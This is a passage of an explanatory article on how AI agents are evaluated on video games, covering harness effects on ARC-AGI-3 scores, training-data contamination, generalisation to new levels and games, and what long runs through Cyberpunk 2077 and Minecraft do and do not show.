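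OpenAI's comparison is strong evidence that Sol could do much more than it showed in the official harness, because neither setting gives the model any information about the games. OpenAI doesn't give separate scores for the two changes, so how much each contributed is unclear.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised scores much more with Schema, a harness introduced in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write a program that imitates the game, check the program's predictions against what happens in the game, and use the program to plan before making a move. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public set. Sol therefore has three scores on the same 25 games: 13.3%, 38.3% and 95.35%.

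Reruns account for part of the last figure. Zeng and colleagues ran Sol once at a high reasoning setting, reran every game that scored below 80 at the maximum setting, and kept the better result. If a game is equally likely to score 60 or 100 on each run, its average is 80, but this rule raises it to 90 without any improvement in play. The rule can't raise a score from 13% to 95%, but it does inflate the exact figure. The team's 98.98% came from two models, with Claude Opus 4.8 playing first and Claude Fable 5 replaying the weaker games, so it isn't a score for either model alone.

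NVIDIA (2026) then reached 100% on the public set with Claude Opus 5, completing all 183 levels. Its system, AVO, has persistent memory, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. The researchers had built it to speed up programs on graphics chips and changed only the tools and the scoring for ARC-AGI-3, so it is less likely to contain tricks for particular games. NVIDIA presents the result as a rise from a 30% baseline for the model alone, but that baseline appears to be a semi-private score, so the gain on the public set could be larger or smaller than 70 points.

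### Astra's 62.7% and 99.9%

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, this time on the semi-private set. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward the notes it selects. The "Provider Adapter" uses OpenAI's method for preserving reasoning between requests, along with compaction. These are essentially the two settings from July.

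| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the same level, the adapter added between 36 and 60 points, and it helped most when the model thought least. In the standard harness, more thinking before each move seems to have made up for some of the reasoning the model had lost, whereas with the adapter it had lost little. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

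The adapter runs scored higher and cost less than the standard runs. They cost between $17,332 and $19,285, compared with $26,098 to $48,090 for the standard runs in the table. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

Constantin also criticises a comparison that spread widely at Astra's launch, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra used the adapter and Sol used the standard harness, so part of the gap came from the adapter rather than the model. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

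That criticism is right, but the title of Constantin's article goes too far. Astra beat Sol by 55 points in the same harness on the same set, which is more than the adapter added at most levels of effort. When OpenAI gave Sol the same kind of memory, Sol reached only 38.3%, though that was on the public games. A good memory was probably necessary for the 99.9% score, but Astra also had to be a much better model than Sol to use it so well.

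The latest results show the same split. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these scores from December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal doesn't name the set, but it is presumably the semi-private one that ARC Prize uses for leading models. Astra leads Gemini by 20.5 points in the standard harness and by 2.5 with the adapters. Much of that narrowing must come from the ceiling, since neither model can score much above 97.5%. The adapter scores show that both models can master these games, but the scores are now almost useless for deciding which model is better at them.

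### Should every model get the same harness?

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep a common harness. According to The Decoder, it wants to measure the model's own intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into a task-specific system. In one test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The designers had evidently solved much of the first game themselves.

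The software around a model can help it in subtle ways. ARC Prize describes an agent called Reki, which won second place in an early round of the 2026 competition. Its software contains rules that favour clicking on small, button-like shapes in rare colours. These rules help in many games, but a person came up with them, and the benchmark is supposed to test whether the agent can discover such things for itself.

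OpenAI objects that a common harness isn't neutral. It trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and its products preserve that reasoning, so a harness that deletes it tests the models under conditions most users never encounter. The standard harness also rewards models for writing good notes to themselves, a skill some companies may have trained more than others. Claude Fable 5.2 may lead on that harness because it understands the games better, takes better notes, or both.

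François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, rejects harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report them along with the cost, according to Noqta. This seems a sensible standard. It permits retained reasoning and compaction because they would work just as well for a long programming job, but it clearly excludes Reki's rule about buttons.

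Schema is harder to classify. Its advice to write a program of the game and test it contains no facts about any particular game, but it is still a strategy that people supplied. In July that strategy looked like human help, but by September Astra was doing at least part of it without Schema, by turning games into compact logical rules.

ARC Prize now reports the two conditions separately, which is better than choosing one. The adapter score is more useful for deciding whether to use Astra in OpenAI's coding software, because that software preserves the model's reasoning. The standard score is more useful to a researcher comparing how much different companies' models have improved, or measuring how well a model performs when it has to manage its own notes.

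Open models can benefit from elaborate software too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open Qwen model that ran for nine hours on one graphics card without internet access. The agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and it scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, but under different test conditions and without such files or scripts, so the scores don't show that the Qwen model is better. The agent also runs on Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, so one company's software can support another company's model.

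This suggests a better common harness, which would give every model a log of its play so that it didn't have to work out the game again before each move. Unlike hidden reasoning, a log can readily be moved from one provider's model to another's. The toolkit project Strands Agents describes a harness that writes every move and result to a log outside the model, so that the model can look up only the parts it needs. The research behind it found that this harness scored about as well on ARC-AGI-3 as Schema and another specialised harness, using between a quarter and a sixth of the tokens.

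## Does a high score show skill at new games or knowledge of old ones?

Even in a fair harness, an agent may score well because it already knows the game. Suppose an agent finishes a level of a platform game, in which the player runs and jumps over gaps. It may have memorised when to press each button on that level. It may have learned to judge gaps and enemies, which would let it finish new levels too. Or it may learn so quickly that it could do well at a game with completely different rules. A single run through a familiar level looks the same in all three cases. A tester has to change the timing, the level or the whole game to tell them apart.

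### Memorised routes

The original Atari emulator was deterministic, so an agent could score highly without watching the screen. Machado and colleagues showed this with the Brute, a program that searches for one good sequence of moves and replays it. Its scores fell sharply once the researchers made the emulator less predictable.

Many testers had already tried to vary episodes by having the agent do nothing for a random number of moves, up to 30, at the start. But that creates only about 30 different openings, and an agent could learn a route for each. With Machado and colleagues' sticky actions, the emulator has a 25% chance, on every frame of the episode, of repeating the last action instead of carrying out the new one. If a route depends on ten exactly timed moves, all ten happen on time in only 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, of episodes. An agent that reacts to the screen can recover from a late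 jump, but one that replays a fixed sequence will probably run into the next enemy.

Sticky actions don't change the game's layout, though. An agent can still spend its whole training in the same few mazes, so a good score doesn't show that it could play well in a new one.

### New levels of the same game

In 2018, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun to test whether agents' skill carries over to new levels. The player in this platform game has to reach a coin, and software generates each level with different gaps and monsters. The researchers trained eight agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth on an unlimited supply. They then tested all nine on levels none had seen.

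The agent with 100 levels played each one tens of thousands of times, while the ninth agent played about two million levels once each. Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. This difference, called the generalisation gap, was substantial with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and some of it remained even with 16,000. A person would probably need only a few levels to learn the game.

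The gap arises because an agent gets the same reward whether it judges the width of a pit or remembers that a jump comes just after a certain pattern of bricks. Remembering the bricks is enough when there are 100 levels, but it doesn't help when there are two million.

Procgen, which OpenAI researchers released a year later, extended the test to 16 games. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels again did much worse on new ones, and some games took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In another experiment, agents trained on levels in a fixed order, as in most commercial games. They got through the first several levels and seemed to be making good progress, but tests on levels in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. A benchmark that counts how far an agent gets through a game's fixed levels can give the same false impression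 if the agent has trained on that game.

### The agents that ran past the coin

A test on new levels can still miss an important failure. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right end of the level, so an agent that heads for the coin gets the same reward as one that just runs to the right. In 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on the ordinary game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged monsters and jumped over pits, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their skills in the new setting but pursued the wrong goal.

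In another of their games, the player used keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

An ordinary success rate would have hidden both problems. An agent that finishes 95% of new CoinRun levels looks excellent as long as the coin stays at the end. Placing the coin randomly in a few per cent of the training levels made the mistake much rarer, but the researchers knew which coincidence to break. A large commercial game may contain hundreds of such coincidences that nobody has listed.

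Written instructions make such tests easier to design, because the same scene can come with different goals. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes generated training games with paired tasks. In one pair, the scene is identical, but one instruction is to shoot all the red targets and the other is to shoot all the blue ones. The researchers reject the game if a scripted player that goes for the wrong colour doesn't fail.

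### When the walkthrough is in the training data

Agents built on language models can contain information about a game they have never played. Their training data come largely from the internet, which includes Minecraft wikis, maps of Pokémon caves and complete scripts of story games. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of such material in the training data. A model might learn from it that mining diamond requires an iron pickaxe, or learn the solution to a puzzle it is about to face.

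Companies rarely publish their training data, so testers have to look for signs of contamination in what a model writes. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of story-driven adventure games, asked models about specific situations in the games, using questions they could hardly answer by reasoning alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of knowing the games. GPT-4o showed signs of contamination, mixed with invented details, on three of ten questions. In one case it knew a specific detail about the game but failed to carry out the corresponding action when it played, and it did worse than Claude on the benchmark overall.

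So knowledge about a game is different from the ability to play it. But ten questions are too few to show that a model has no such knowledge, because a model that could answer a fifth of such questions would still have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of answering none of the ten correctly.

Hu and colleagues used less direct tests in lmgame-Bench. For Super Mario Bros, they shuffled pictures from the first level and asked models to put them back in order. A model that can do this may know what lies ahead before it appears on the screen. Only a few models did moderately well, and they didn't systematically play better. Unless the researchers hid the game's countdown clock, a model could have ordered the pictures by reading it. That would make contamination look worse than it is, so the reassuring result probably stands.

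The results for Ace Attorney were more worrying. The player is a defence lawyer who has to spot contradictions in testimony, and fans have posted transcripts of the whole game. Hu and colleagues measured how closely each model's output resembled these transcripts. They used a neural network that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For two vectors u and v, the usual measure of similarity is

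cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Models whose output was more similar to the transcripts also scored higher, and the relationship was especially strong among six of the models.

The correlation alone doesn't prove that the models were remembering, because a model that reasons correctly will also name the same evidence as the transcript. The researchers therefore masked names, paraphrased the text and made the models reason explicitly. The correlation disappeared, and the ranking of the models matched the quality of their reasoning instead. This is better evidence that memory had helped before. But with only six models, even a correlation of 0.8 would fall just short of statistical significance, so a moderate effect of memory could have remained undetected.

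Hu and colleagues didn't test the other four games, including Tetris and 2048, because these have so many possible positions that a model is unlikely to have seen the exact one it faces. The model could still use memorised advice instead of memorised moves. For example, many websites tell 2048 players to keep the highest tile in a corner, which works in almost any position.

### What "held-out" means for SIMA 2

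The SIMA Team kept Minecraft and ASKA out of SIMA 2's gameplay training, but couldn't remove the knowledge of them that Gemini had gained from text. In Minecraft, the team wanted to test how far the agent could use that knowledge in a game it had never played.

SIMA 1, which didn't have Gemini's knowledge, completed only two of the 50 types of Minecraft task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. *SIMA 2* reports successes in 26 types, including gathering coal and fighting zombies and skeletons. That is a much wider range, but it isn't a 52% success rate. The agent tried each type from 15 starting configurations. If a single success was enough for a type to count, an agent that succeeded in 5% of its attempts at a type would still have a 54% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of getting credit for that type.

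ASKA, released in June 2024, is a better test of how agents handle an unfamiliar game. SIMA 1 could do little there beyond opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher. When told to find a campfire, SIMA 2 looked around, recognised one in the distance and walked to it. It could also read the buttons in menus it had never seen.

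But ASKA resembles Valheim, which SIMA 2 trained on. Both are Viking survival games in which players gather wood, make tools and put up buildings. If Gemini's training data ran to the end of 2024, it could also have included early guides to ASKA. The result is good evidence that SIMA 2 can use its skills in a new game of a familiar kind, which most earlier agents could not do.

The team also tried The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player cleans up a planet with a hand-held suction tool. SIMA 2 worked out how to use the tool from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen, and got through the first 15 to 20 minutes. But a person gave it instructions throughout, so it didn't have to figure out the game's goals. The test was also a demonstration, with no repeated trials or success rate.

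### Games made for the test

A model may have read about every published game, so testers can make new ones. Ying and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the 100 games in AI GameStore from descriptions of popular titles. Software checked each draft for bugs, then a person played it and asked for changes an average of 4.7 times. Each game took about half an hour to make. The person can also ask for variants with different rules, so testers can keep adding new games. The researchers keep 90% of the games private.

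One study compared seven models from 2025 with 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes each. The best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most games. The models had the most trouble when a game required memory, planning or working out how its world behaved. Slow reactions can't be the main explanation for the low scores, because the test software paused the game every second and the models did no better at puzzles and turn-based games than at the rest.

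These games have new code but often reuse old ideas. People who compared clips rated the mechanics of the copies 85.6 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, against 16.8 for unrelated games. A model might therefore have learned a good strategy from the original. That would have raised its score, so it can't explain why the models did so badly. But some of the human players had presumably played the originals too, which may have made the gap between humans and models wider than it would be with completely new games.

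GVGAI-LLM, which Li, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes it even easier to produce new games. It uses a language in which a few lines define what each object does and how the player wins. A researcher can make a harmless wall deadly by changing a rule, without drawing or programming anything else. The model sees each scene as a grid of text characters. Models at the time made basic errors in planning and in working out where things were. In NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Julian Togelius, one of the researchers, said that all the language models "absolutely suck" on an updated game benchmark.

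ARC Prize made the games in ARC-AGI-3 by hand. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* puts the total at 135, of which only 25 are public. A secret game can't appear in a walkthrough, but secrecy doesn't make the games completely unfamiliar. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a case from an earlier ARC benchmark, in which the tasks are grids of numbers that the website displays as colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the numbers by their correct colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it about the colours or named the benchmark. It had evidently learned the format of ARC tasks in training, though not necessarily any hidden answers. In the same way, models that came out after March 2026 may have trained on ARC-AGI-3's public games, or on imitations of them.

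Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system, replaces the game's code with a world model, a neural network that generates the next picture from what has happened so far and what the player does. A tester can describe a forest or a city street and have the agent walk through it. Every world is newly generated, so its exact layout can't be in the agent's training data.

In one experiment, SIMA 2 practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. The SIMA Team then tested it in generated natural landscapes, where it had to find things like a red mushroom, and it improved on most of these tasks as well. The main weakness is that a Gemini model judged the videos, as it had during practice, because Genie 3 has no ground-truth record of where the mushroom is. The tasks also mostly tested navigation. A generated forest can test that well, but it doesn't have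 crafting rules to discover or a story to finish.

### A new game can still require old skills

Some agents do well in games they have never seen because they have practised the same skills elsewhere. Liu and colleagues trained Script2Play, a small model, without any recordings of people playing. An AI coding agent generated 41 Roblox games and wrote a scripted expert player for each. These scripted players could read the game's internal state but had to play with an ordinary keyboard and mouse. Script2Play learned to imitate 150 hours of scripted play, about 123 from these games and 27 from Minecraft.

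The researchers then tested it on five games from OmniGameArena, which run on a different game engine and were not in its training. It averaged 0.640 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general model in the comparison, averaged 0.473. This result appears to show the general ability that testers are looking for.

But the researchers also trained separate versions on one category of skill each, and the results look quite different:

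| Training | Shooting game | Obstacle course | Survival on falling tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat and shooting | 0.722 | 0.066 | 0.108 |
| Running and jumping | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.139 |
| Dodging and survival | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.744 |
| Random play | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.088 |

Each version did well only in the game that matched its training and played at or near random level in the others. Some skills interfered with each other. Agents that had also practised running and jumping kept moving forward in the survival game and fell sooner.

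Liu and colleagues chose the training categories by surveying popular games and the tasks in public benchmarks. That is a sensible way to build a useful agent, but it means that the held-out games tested skills already covered in training. The score of 0.640 shows that Script2Play can shoot, jump and dodge in worlds with a new appearance and new physics, but not that it could learn a skill left out of its training.

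*Game-TARS* (2025) directly compares an agent from the Chinese company ByteDance with human newcomers. The agent played four browser games outside its training, including a racing game and Temple Run, and beat the newcomers in two. The researchers used the agent's best result from at least five runs and the best result from at least four people. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is typically more than one standard deviation above the average, so neither figure represents normal play. The games also paused while the agent computed, which is a large advantage in games that are mostly about reacting in time.

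General models have meanwhile become strong at Minecraft. In Liu and colleagues' tests of 2026 models, Gemini 4 Argon completed 82.7% of Minecraft tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol 74.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 68.9%, compared with 69.6% for Script2Play, which had trained on the game. But Minecraft is one of the most written-about games, so it is hard to say how much of the general models' success depends on that writing. The same models' scores in unfamiliar 3-D games would help, but the OmniGameArena comparison used older general models.

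### Learning a new game in tens of hours

Togelius and colleagues at New York University argued in 2026 that decades of success at games have given a misleading picture of AI. According to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, they think a truly general player should learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without prior exposure to the game or a huge amount of simulated play. This standard is not especially harsh, since Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* says that an average player usually works out even completely new mechanics in under ten hours.

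The researchers see a different obstacle for each kind of system. Reinforcement-learning agents need millions or billions of simulated plays, and then may fail when the colours on the screen change. Planning programs, such as chess engines, need a fast and accurate simulation to try out moves, which most modern games don't provide. Language models do poorly at unfamiliar games, and their successes at well-known ones often depend on a harness built for that game.

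The first point fits the results from CoinRun and Procgen well. The point about language models also looked strong when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. The best verified score was then 0.51%, according to Zeng and colleagues. But ARC Prize's *Results* show later scores of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November.

Part of that rise comes from the change of harness, since the 7.78% was scored in the standard harness and the figures near 100% match scores with the Provider Adapter. Still, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, on games it had no instructions for. It also seems unlikely that systems got the answers through an unofficial route. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the separate competition with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline, where nobody can send it hints during the test.

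Many current models lack this ability. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 78.1% of ARC-AGI-2, a set of static puzzles, in October but scored only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Grok 4.7 scored 61.4% on the first and 10.05% on the second. Solving a puzzle from a few examples is apparently much easier for these models than finding out what the puzzle is by acting, although a better harness might raise their scores.

Astra's results also weaken the argument about planning. When ARC Prize gave it a tool for running code, it wrote its own simulations. In a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the guards would patrol, then checked the predictions against what happened. An agent that can do this doesn't need the game's developers to supply a simulator. Without the code tool but with the Provider Adapter, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level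 on average than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could solve the games.

So it is no longer true that language models can't learn small, unfamiliar games. But in ARC Prize's study, people attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, or about ten minutes each. Someone who spends 30 hours learning a large strategy game spends 180 times as long. They also have to remember much more, give up early habits that turn out to be bad and, in many games, train their reactions. ARC-AGI-3 tests none of this. Its games wait for the player, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. ARC Prize itself says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

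Longer runs don't settle the question either. GPT-6 Astra completed Portal in 24 hours, but Portal came out in 2007 and solutions to its puzzles have been online ever since. SIMA 2's practice in ASKA comes closer to settling it, because the game was new to the agent and it improved until it could build a shelter, though that is still an early step in the game.

A proper test would need a large game released after the model's training data ended. The agent and a group of skilled players could each play it for 30 hours, and the testers could measure both after one, ten and 30 hours. They would have to count the total playing time across all copies of the game, because 100 copies running for half an hour give an agent 50 hours of experience. The NYU standard remains unmet until someone runs such a test, but there is less reason to think it is far out of reach than there was at the start of 2026.

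### Is prior knowledge part of ability?

People don't learn games from scratch either. Someone who starts a platform game already knows that ladders are for climbing and that spikes hurt. In 2018, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues redrew a simple game to remove such clues, for example by replacing recognisable objects with plain or misleading patterns. People needed about two minutes to finish the original and more than 20 for a version without the clues. It would be strange to call the faster players less intelligent for using what they knew.

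A skilled human player has usually played hundreds of other games, so a fair test can't require an agent to start with no knowledge. The NYU standard is reasonable only if "from scratch" means the agent has never encountered that particular game.

How much prior knowledge matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. A person looking for a Minecraft companion has no reason to care whether it learned the recipes from a wiki or by experiment. But the source matters a great deal if the score is supposed to show how the agent would cope with an unfamiliar machine. Knowing that a ladder can be climbed is part of general ability, because it helps in thousands of other places. A score that depends on knowing which lever opens the third door is almost useless for predicting how the agent will do in the next game, since that knowledge only helps at that door.

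A Minecraft recipe lies somewhere in between, and a tester can change the recipe to find out how much an agent relies on it. Scientific American has published a related proposal, the "Gardner test", in which an AI learns the rules only when the game begins. In a version of Minecraft where a pickaxe needs clay instead of wood, an agent that follows the wiki will fail at first, and the tester can see how soon it notices. If two agents both complete 80% of tasks in the normal game, but the first completes 75% in the altered game and the second 30%, the second evidently depends much more on what it has read. The tester should give the altered game to experienced people too. If they also drop from 80% to 30%, the new recipes may have made the game harder for anyone who knew the old ones.

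## What does finishing a whole game show?

Most benchmark tasks take seconds or minutes, but the main story of a big commercial game can take more than a day. In late 2026, two teams reported that their agents had finished such a game. Lumine 2 completed Cyberpunk 2077 by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse, while four Gemini 4 agents beat Minecraft by writing programs. Both runs were demonstrations, meaning the agents succeeded at least once. A benchmark would repeat the run under fixed conditions and count failures too.

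### Cyberpunk 2077 from the screen

At five actions a second, Lumine 2's 23.7-hour run comes to about 427,000 actions. Faisal describes two memories that the agent uses to choose its actions. One holds the last 24 seconds of play, about 120 screenshots, and the other holds the agent's own reasoning from the past several minutes. If a character mentions a door code, the agent can read it from the screenshots for 24 seconds. After that, the agent presumably has the code only if it repeated the code in its reasoning, and an hour later both records are gone.

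Lumine 2 was trained on over 10,000 hours of data from 134 games, an average of about 75 hours per game. The data evidently included Cyberpunk 2077, because Zou names only the game's expansion, Phantom Liberty, as unseen. The agent may therefore have learned from recordings of people playing the same missions it later completed.

Lumine 2 also finished the main story of Phantom Liberty, and it can't have memorised those missions from gameplay recordings. But the expansion keeps the base game's controls, menus and map symbols, so it is more like a new set of levels than a new game. Faisal reports that in a broader test on 35 games, 14 of them unseen, the agent made hours of progress in every one. "Hours of progress" is a loose measure, since it could also describe an agent that takes four hours to finish one hour's worth of story. In *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる。でも性能は作品によりけり、結構ドジな一面も*,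 Kaneko (2026) notes that performance varies from game to game and that the agent can be quite clumsy.

Zou reports that basic control is no longer the main obstacle. The recurring failures come from memory and in-context learning, which means learning something new during play without further training. In GTAGym, by contrast, most of the failures that Chen and colleagues could classify were control failures. The difference is plausible because the GTAGym tests used general models, while Lumine 2 had trained on thousands of hours of people using the controls.

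### Minecraft through code

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes a run with a different interface. Each agent wrote short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library that controls a Minecraft player. A program might make the player walk to a certain place and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. The agent then read a text report of the result and wrote the next program. It never saw a picture of the game, although *Google's Gemini AI Agents Beat Minecraft After 27 Hours* (Leong, 2026) credits the agents with "multimodal reasoning".

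The goal was to kill the Ender Dragon, which counts as beating the game. Faldor and colleagues divide the route into thirteen steps that depend on one another. The players need iron tools and a portal to the Nether, a dangerous underworld, where they gather materials for twelve Eyes of Ender. A thrown eye flies towards the nearest stronghold, where the twelve eyes open a portal to the dragon. One agent threw two eyes from different places, calculated where their paths crossed, and came within 43 metres of the portal room.

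The team won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having run 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error. The players died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes for each player. A few of these deaths were deliberate. Players who jumped into the void returned to their beds, so the agents did this to leave the dragon's island and to reset the dragon when it got stuck. Monsters caused most of the other deaths. The team spent half the run on the island. It took about 21 hours for one of the agents to point out that crystals were healing the dragon, which any guide to the game explains. The tokens for the winning run cost about $520 at an introductory price, or $1,040 at the standard one.

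The researchers gave the agents no strategy and never intervened, but the interface helped them a lot. Mineflayer reports the exact position of nearby blocks, even behind solid rock, and its pathfinding plugin plans routes around obstacles. The agents could also read the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase. Gemini 4 had also learned a lot about Minecraft from its training data. The agents had a web search tool, but none of their programs went online and they mentioned no web source in their chat. This is good but indirect evidence that they didn't look up a walkthrough.

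The game was set to Easy, where monsters do less damage than on Normal and hunger can't kill a player. Faldor and colleagues mention two other projects that had recently killed the dragon. A single Claude Opus 5 agent did it on Normal, but with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. Another system did it on Peaceful, which removes most monsters, in a fixed world chosen for speedruns (attempts to finish as fast as possible). Which of the three did best depends on how much an easier setting, a known world or human-written tools should count against a result.

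The next table sets out what a benchmark would need to report about each of the two main runs.

| | Lumine 2 in Cyberpunk 2077 | Gemini 4 agents in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attempts | Number not given | One, the first launch |
| Success rate | Not given | One out of one |
| Difficulty setting | Not among the headline results | Easy |
| Human help during play | None reported | None |
| Retries within the run | Number not given | 605 deaths; six server restarts |
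| Guidance from the game | Objectives, map markers and automatic saves | Very little |

### When the game remembers the plan

Cyberpunk 2077 displays the current objective on the screen, marks the destination and draws a route to it on a small map. An agent with a memory of a few minutes can follow these directions for a whole day with no record of why it is going anywhere. A 23.7-hour run therefore doesn't require memory of everything that happened in it, because the game usually provides the plan and the agent has to carry out the next step.

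This is still difficult, because the agent has to drive through traffic, win fights and work out what an objective such as "search the apartment" means in a particular room. But a game in which the player had to remember an address from an earlier conversation would be a much harder test of memory than one that marks the address on the map.

*ZETA* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 hours of play through the main story of Grand Theft Auto V by an agent that relies openly on this kind of guidance. The agent receives the full screen, a separate picture of the small map, and any text that software can read from the screen. After the message naming a destination disappears, the harness keeps the destination in the agent's instructions. Play pauses when a second component, the "Brain", needs to review the objective. The agent also trained on about 4,000 hours of people playing the same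 game, more than 50 times Lumine 2's average per game.

Minecraft has no route markers or prompts to build a portal next, so the Gemini agents had to keep track of the plan themselves. They did this by writing notes in a shared memory and posting coordinates in the chat. Their run is therefore better evidence of long-term planning than Lumine 2's, which is far better evidence of skill at visual perception and control.

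### How an unreliable agent can finish

Small error rates already compound over the steps of Minecraft's diamond task, and over a whole game they seem to make finishing unlikely. Suppose a story has 200 stages of about six minutes each, and the agent passes each stage with probability p. If one failure ended the run, the agent would finish with probability p²⁰⁰, which is 13% when p is 99% and less than one in a billion when p is 90%.

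Saves change this completely. If the agent can try each stage up to k times, it passes the stage unless all k attempts fail, so its chance of finishing is

[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]²⁰⁰.

| Success per attempt | One attempt per stage | Up to 3 attempts | Up to 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 82% |
| 90% | Practically 0 | 82% | Practically 100% |
| 99% | 13% | Over 99.9% | Practically 100% |

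An agent that fails half its attempts will probably finish the game if it gets ten tries at every stage. With unlimited tries, an agent that succeeds with probability p on each attempt will finish after an average of 200/p attempts. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, the 99% agent needs about 20.2 hours, the 90% agent 22.2 hours and the 50% agent 40 hours. The 90% agent takes only slightly longer than the 99% agent, although it fails ten times as often.

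The spacing of the saves also matters, because a tester could make the same agent look competent or hopeless by changing it. If the game saves only after every tenth stage, an agent that fails goes back to the last save and has to pass ten stages in a row to reach the next one. The 90% agent then needs about 37 hours on average, and the 50% agent needs about 4,100 hours, or nearly six months of continuous play.

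The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but an agent may try the same wrong door again and again, especially if it has forgotten the earlier attempts. More retries don't help at a stage the agent can't pass, as with the models that all got stuck at the same point in Genshin Impact. Finishing a game with generous saves is therefore weak evidence of an agent's average reliability. It mainly shows that the agent could pass every compulsory stage, which is informative in a long and varied game.

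Minecraft makes failure recoverable in a different way. A player who dies comes back, the team's tunnels and bridges remain, and anyone who reaches the place of death in time can pick up the dropped items. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, and a teammate recovered them with two and a half minutes to spare. Otherwise, the team would have had to gather the materials again, and it had taken more than six hours to bring home the first blaze powder, one of the two ingredients. Such close calls suggest that a second run could easily take much longer, though not necessarily that it would fail. In Minecraft's Hardcore mode, where death is permanent, four players who died this often would almost certainly never have reached the dragon.

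### Faster than a person?

Faisal compares Lumine 2's 23.7 hours with an average of 27.3 hours for human players from HowLongToBeat, so the agent took about 13% less time. But OperoGames' *Cyberpunk 2077* page lists 33 hours for the main story, which would make the difference 28%, and 129 hours for everything in the game. People also stop to look at the view, listen to conversations and take on side jobs, presumably because they are playing for enjoyment rather than speed.

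Skilled players can also be the slowest. GamesRadar's *How long is Cyberpunk 2077?* reports that the head of the game's testing team had spent over 175 hours on one playthrough without finishing, on the hardest difficulty and with a character built for stealth. The more than sevenfold difference between that time and Lumine 2's doesn't show that Lumine 2 plays seven times as well.

Completion times depend on the starting point too. The first *Lumine* agent finished the storyline of Genshin Impact's first region, Mondstadt, in about five hours. Lumine 2 took 14.3 hours on the same storyline, but it started from a fresh account. New players have to build up their characters and unlock parts of the story, so the longer time probably reflects this extra work rather than worse play.

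Whether the Minecraft run looks faster or slower than a person depends on how its hours are counted. The team took 27 hours, well below the 45-hour human median that Faldor and colleagues quote from HowLongToBeat. But there were four players, so the run took 109 player-hours, more than twice the human median. Each player had a program running only about 40% of the time, which leaves roughly 44 hours of actual play, about the same as the median. The team took more than 230 times as long as the human speedrun record for a random world, which is under seven minutes.

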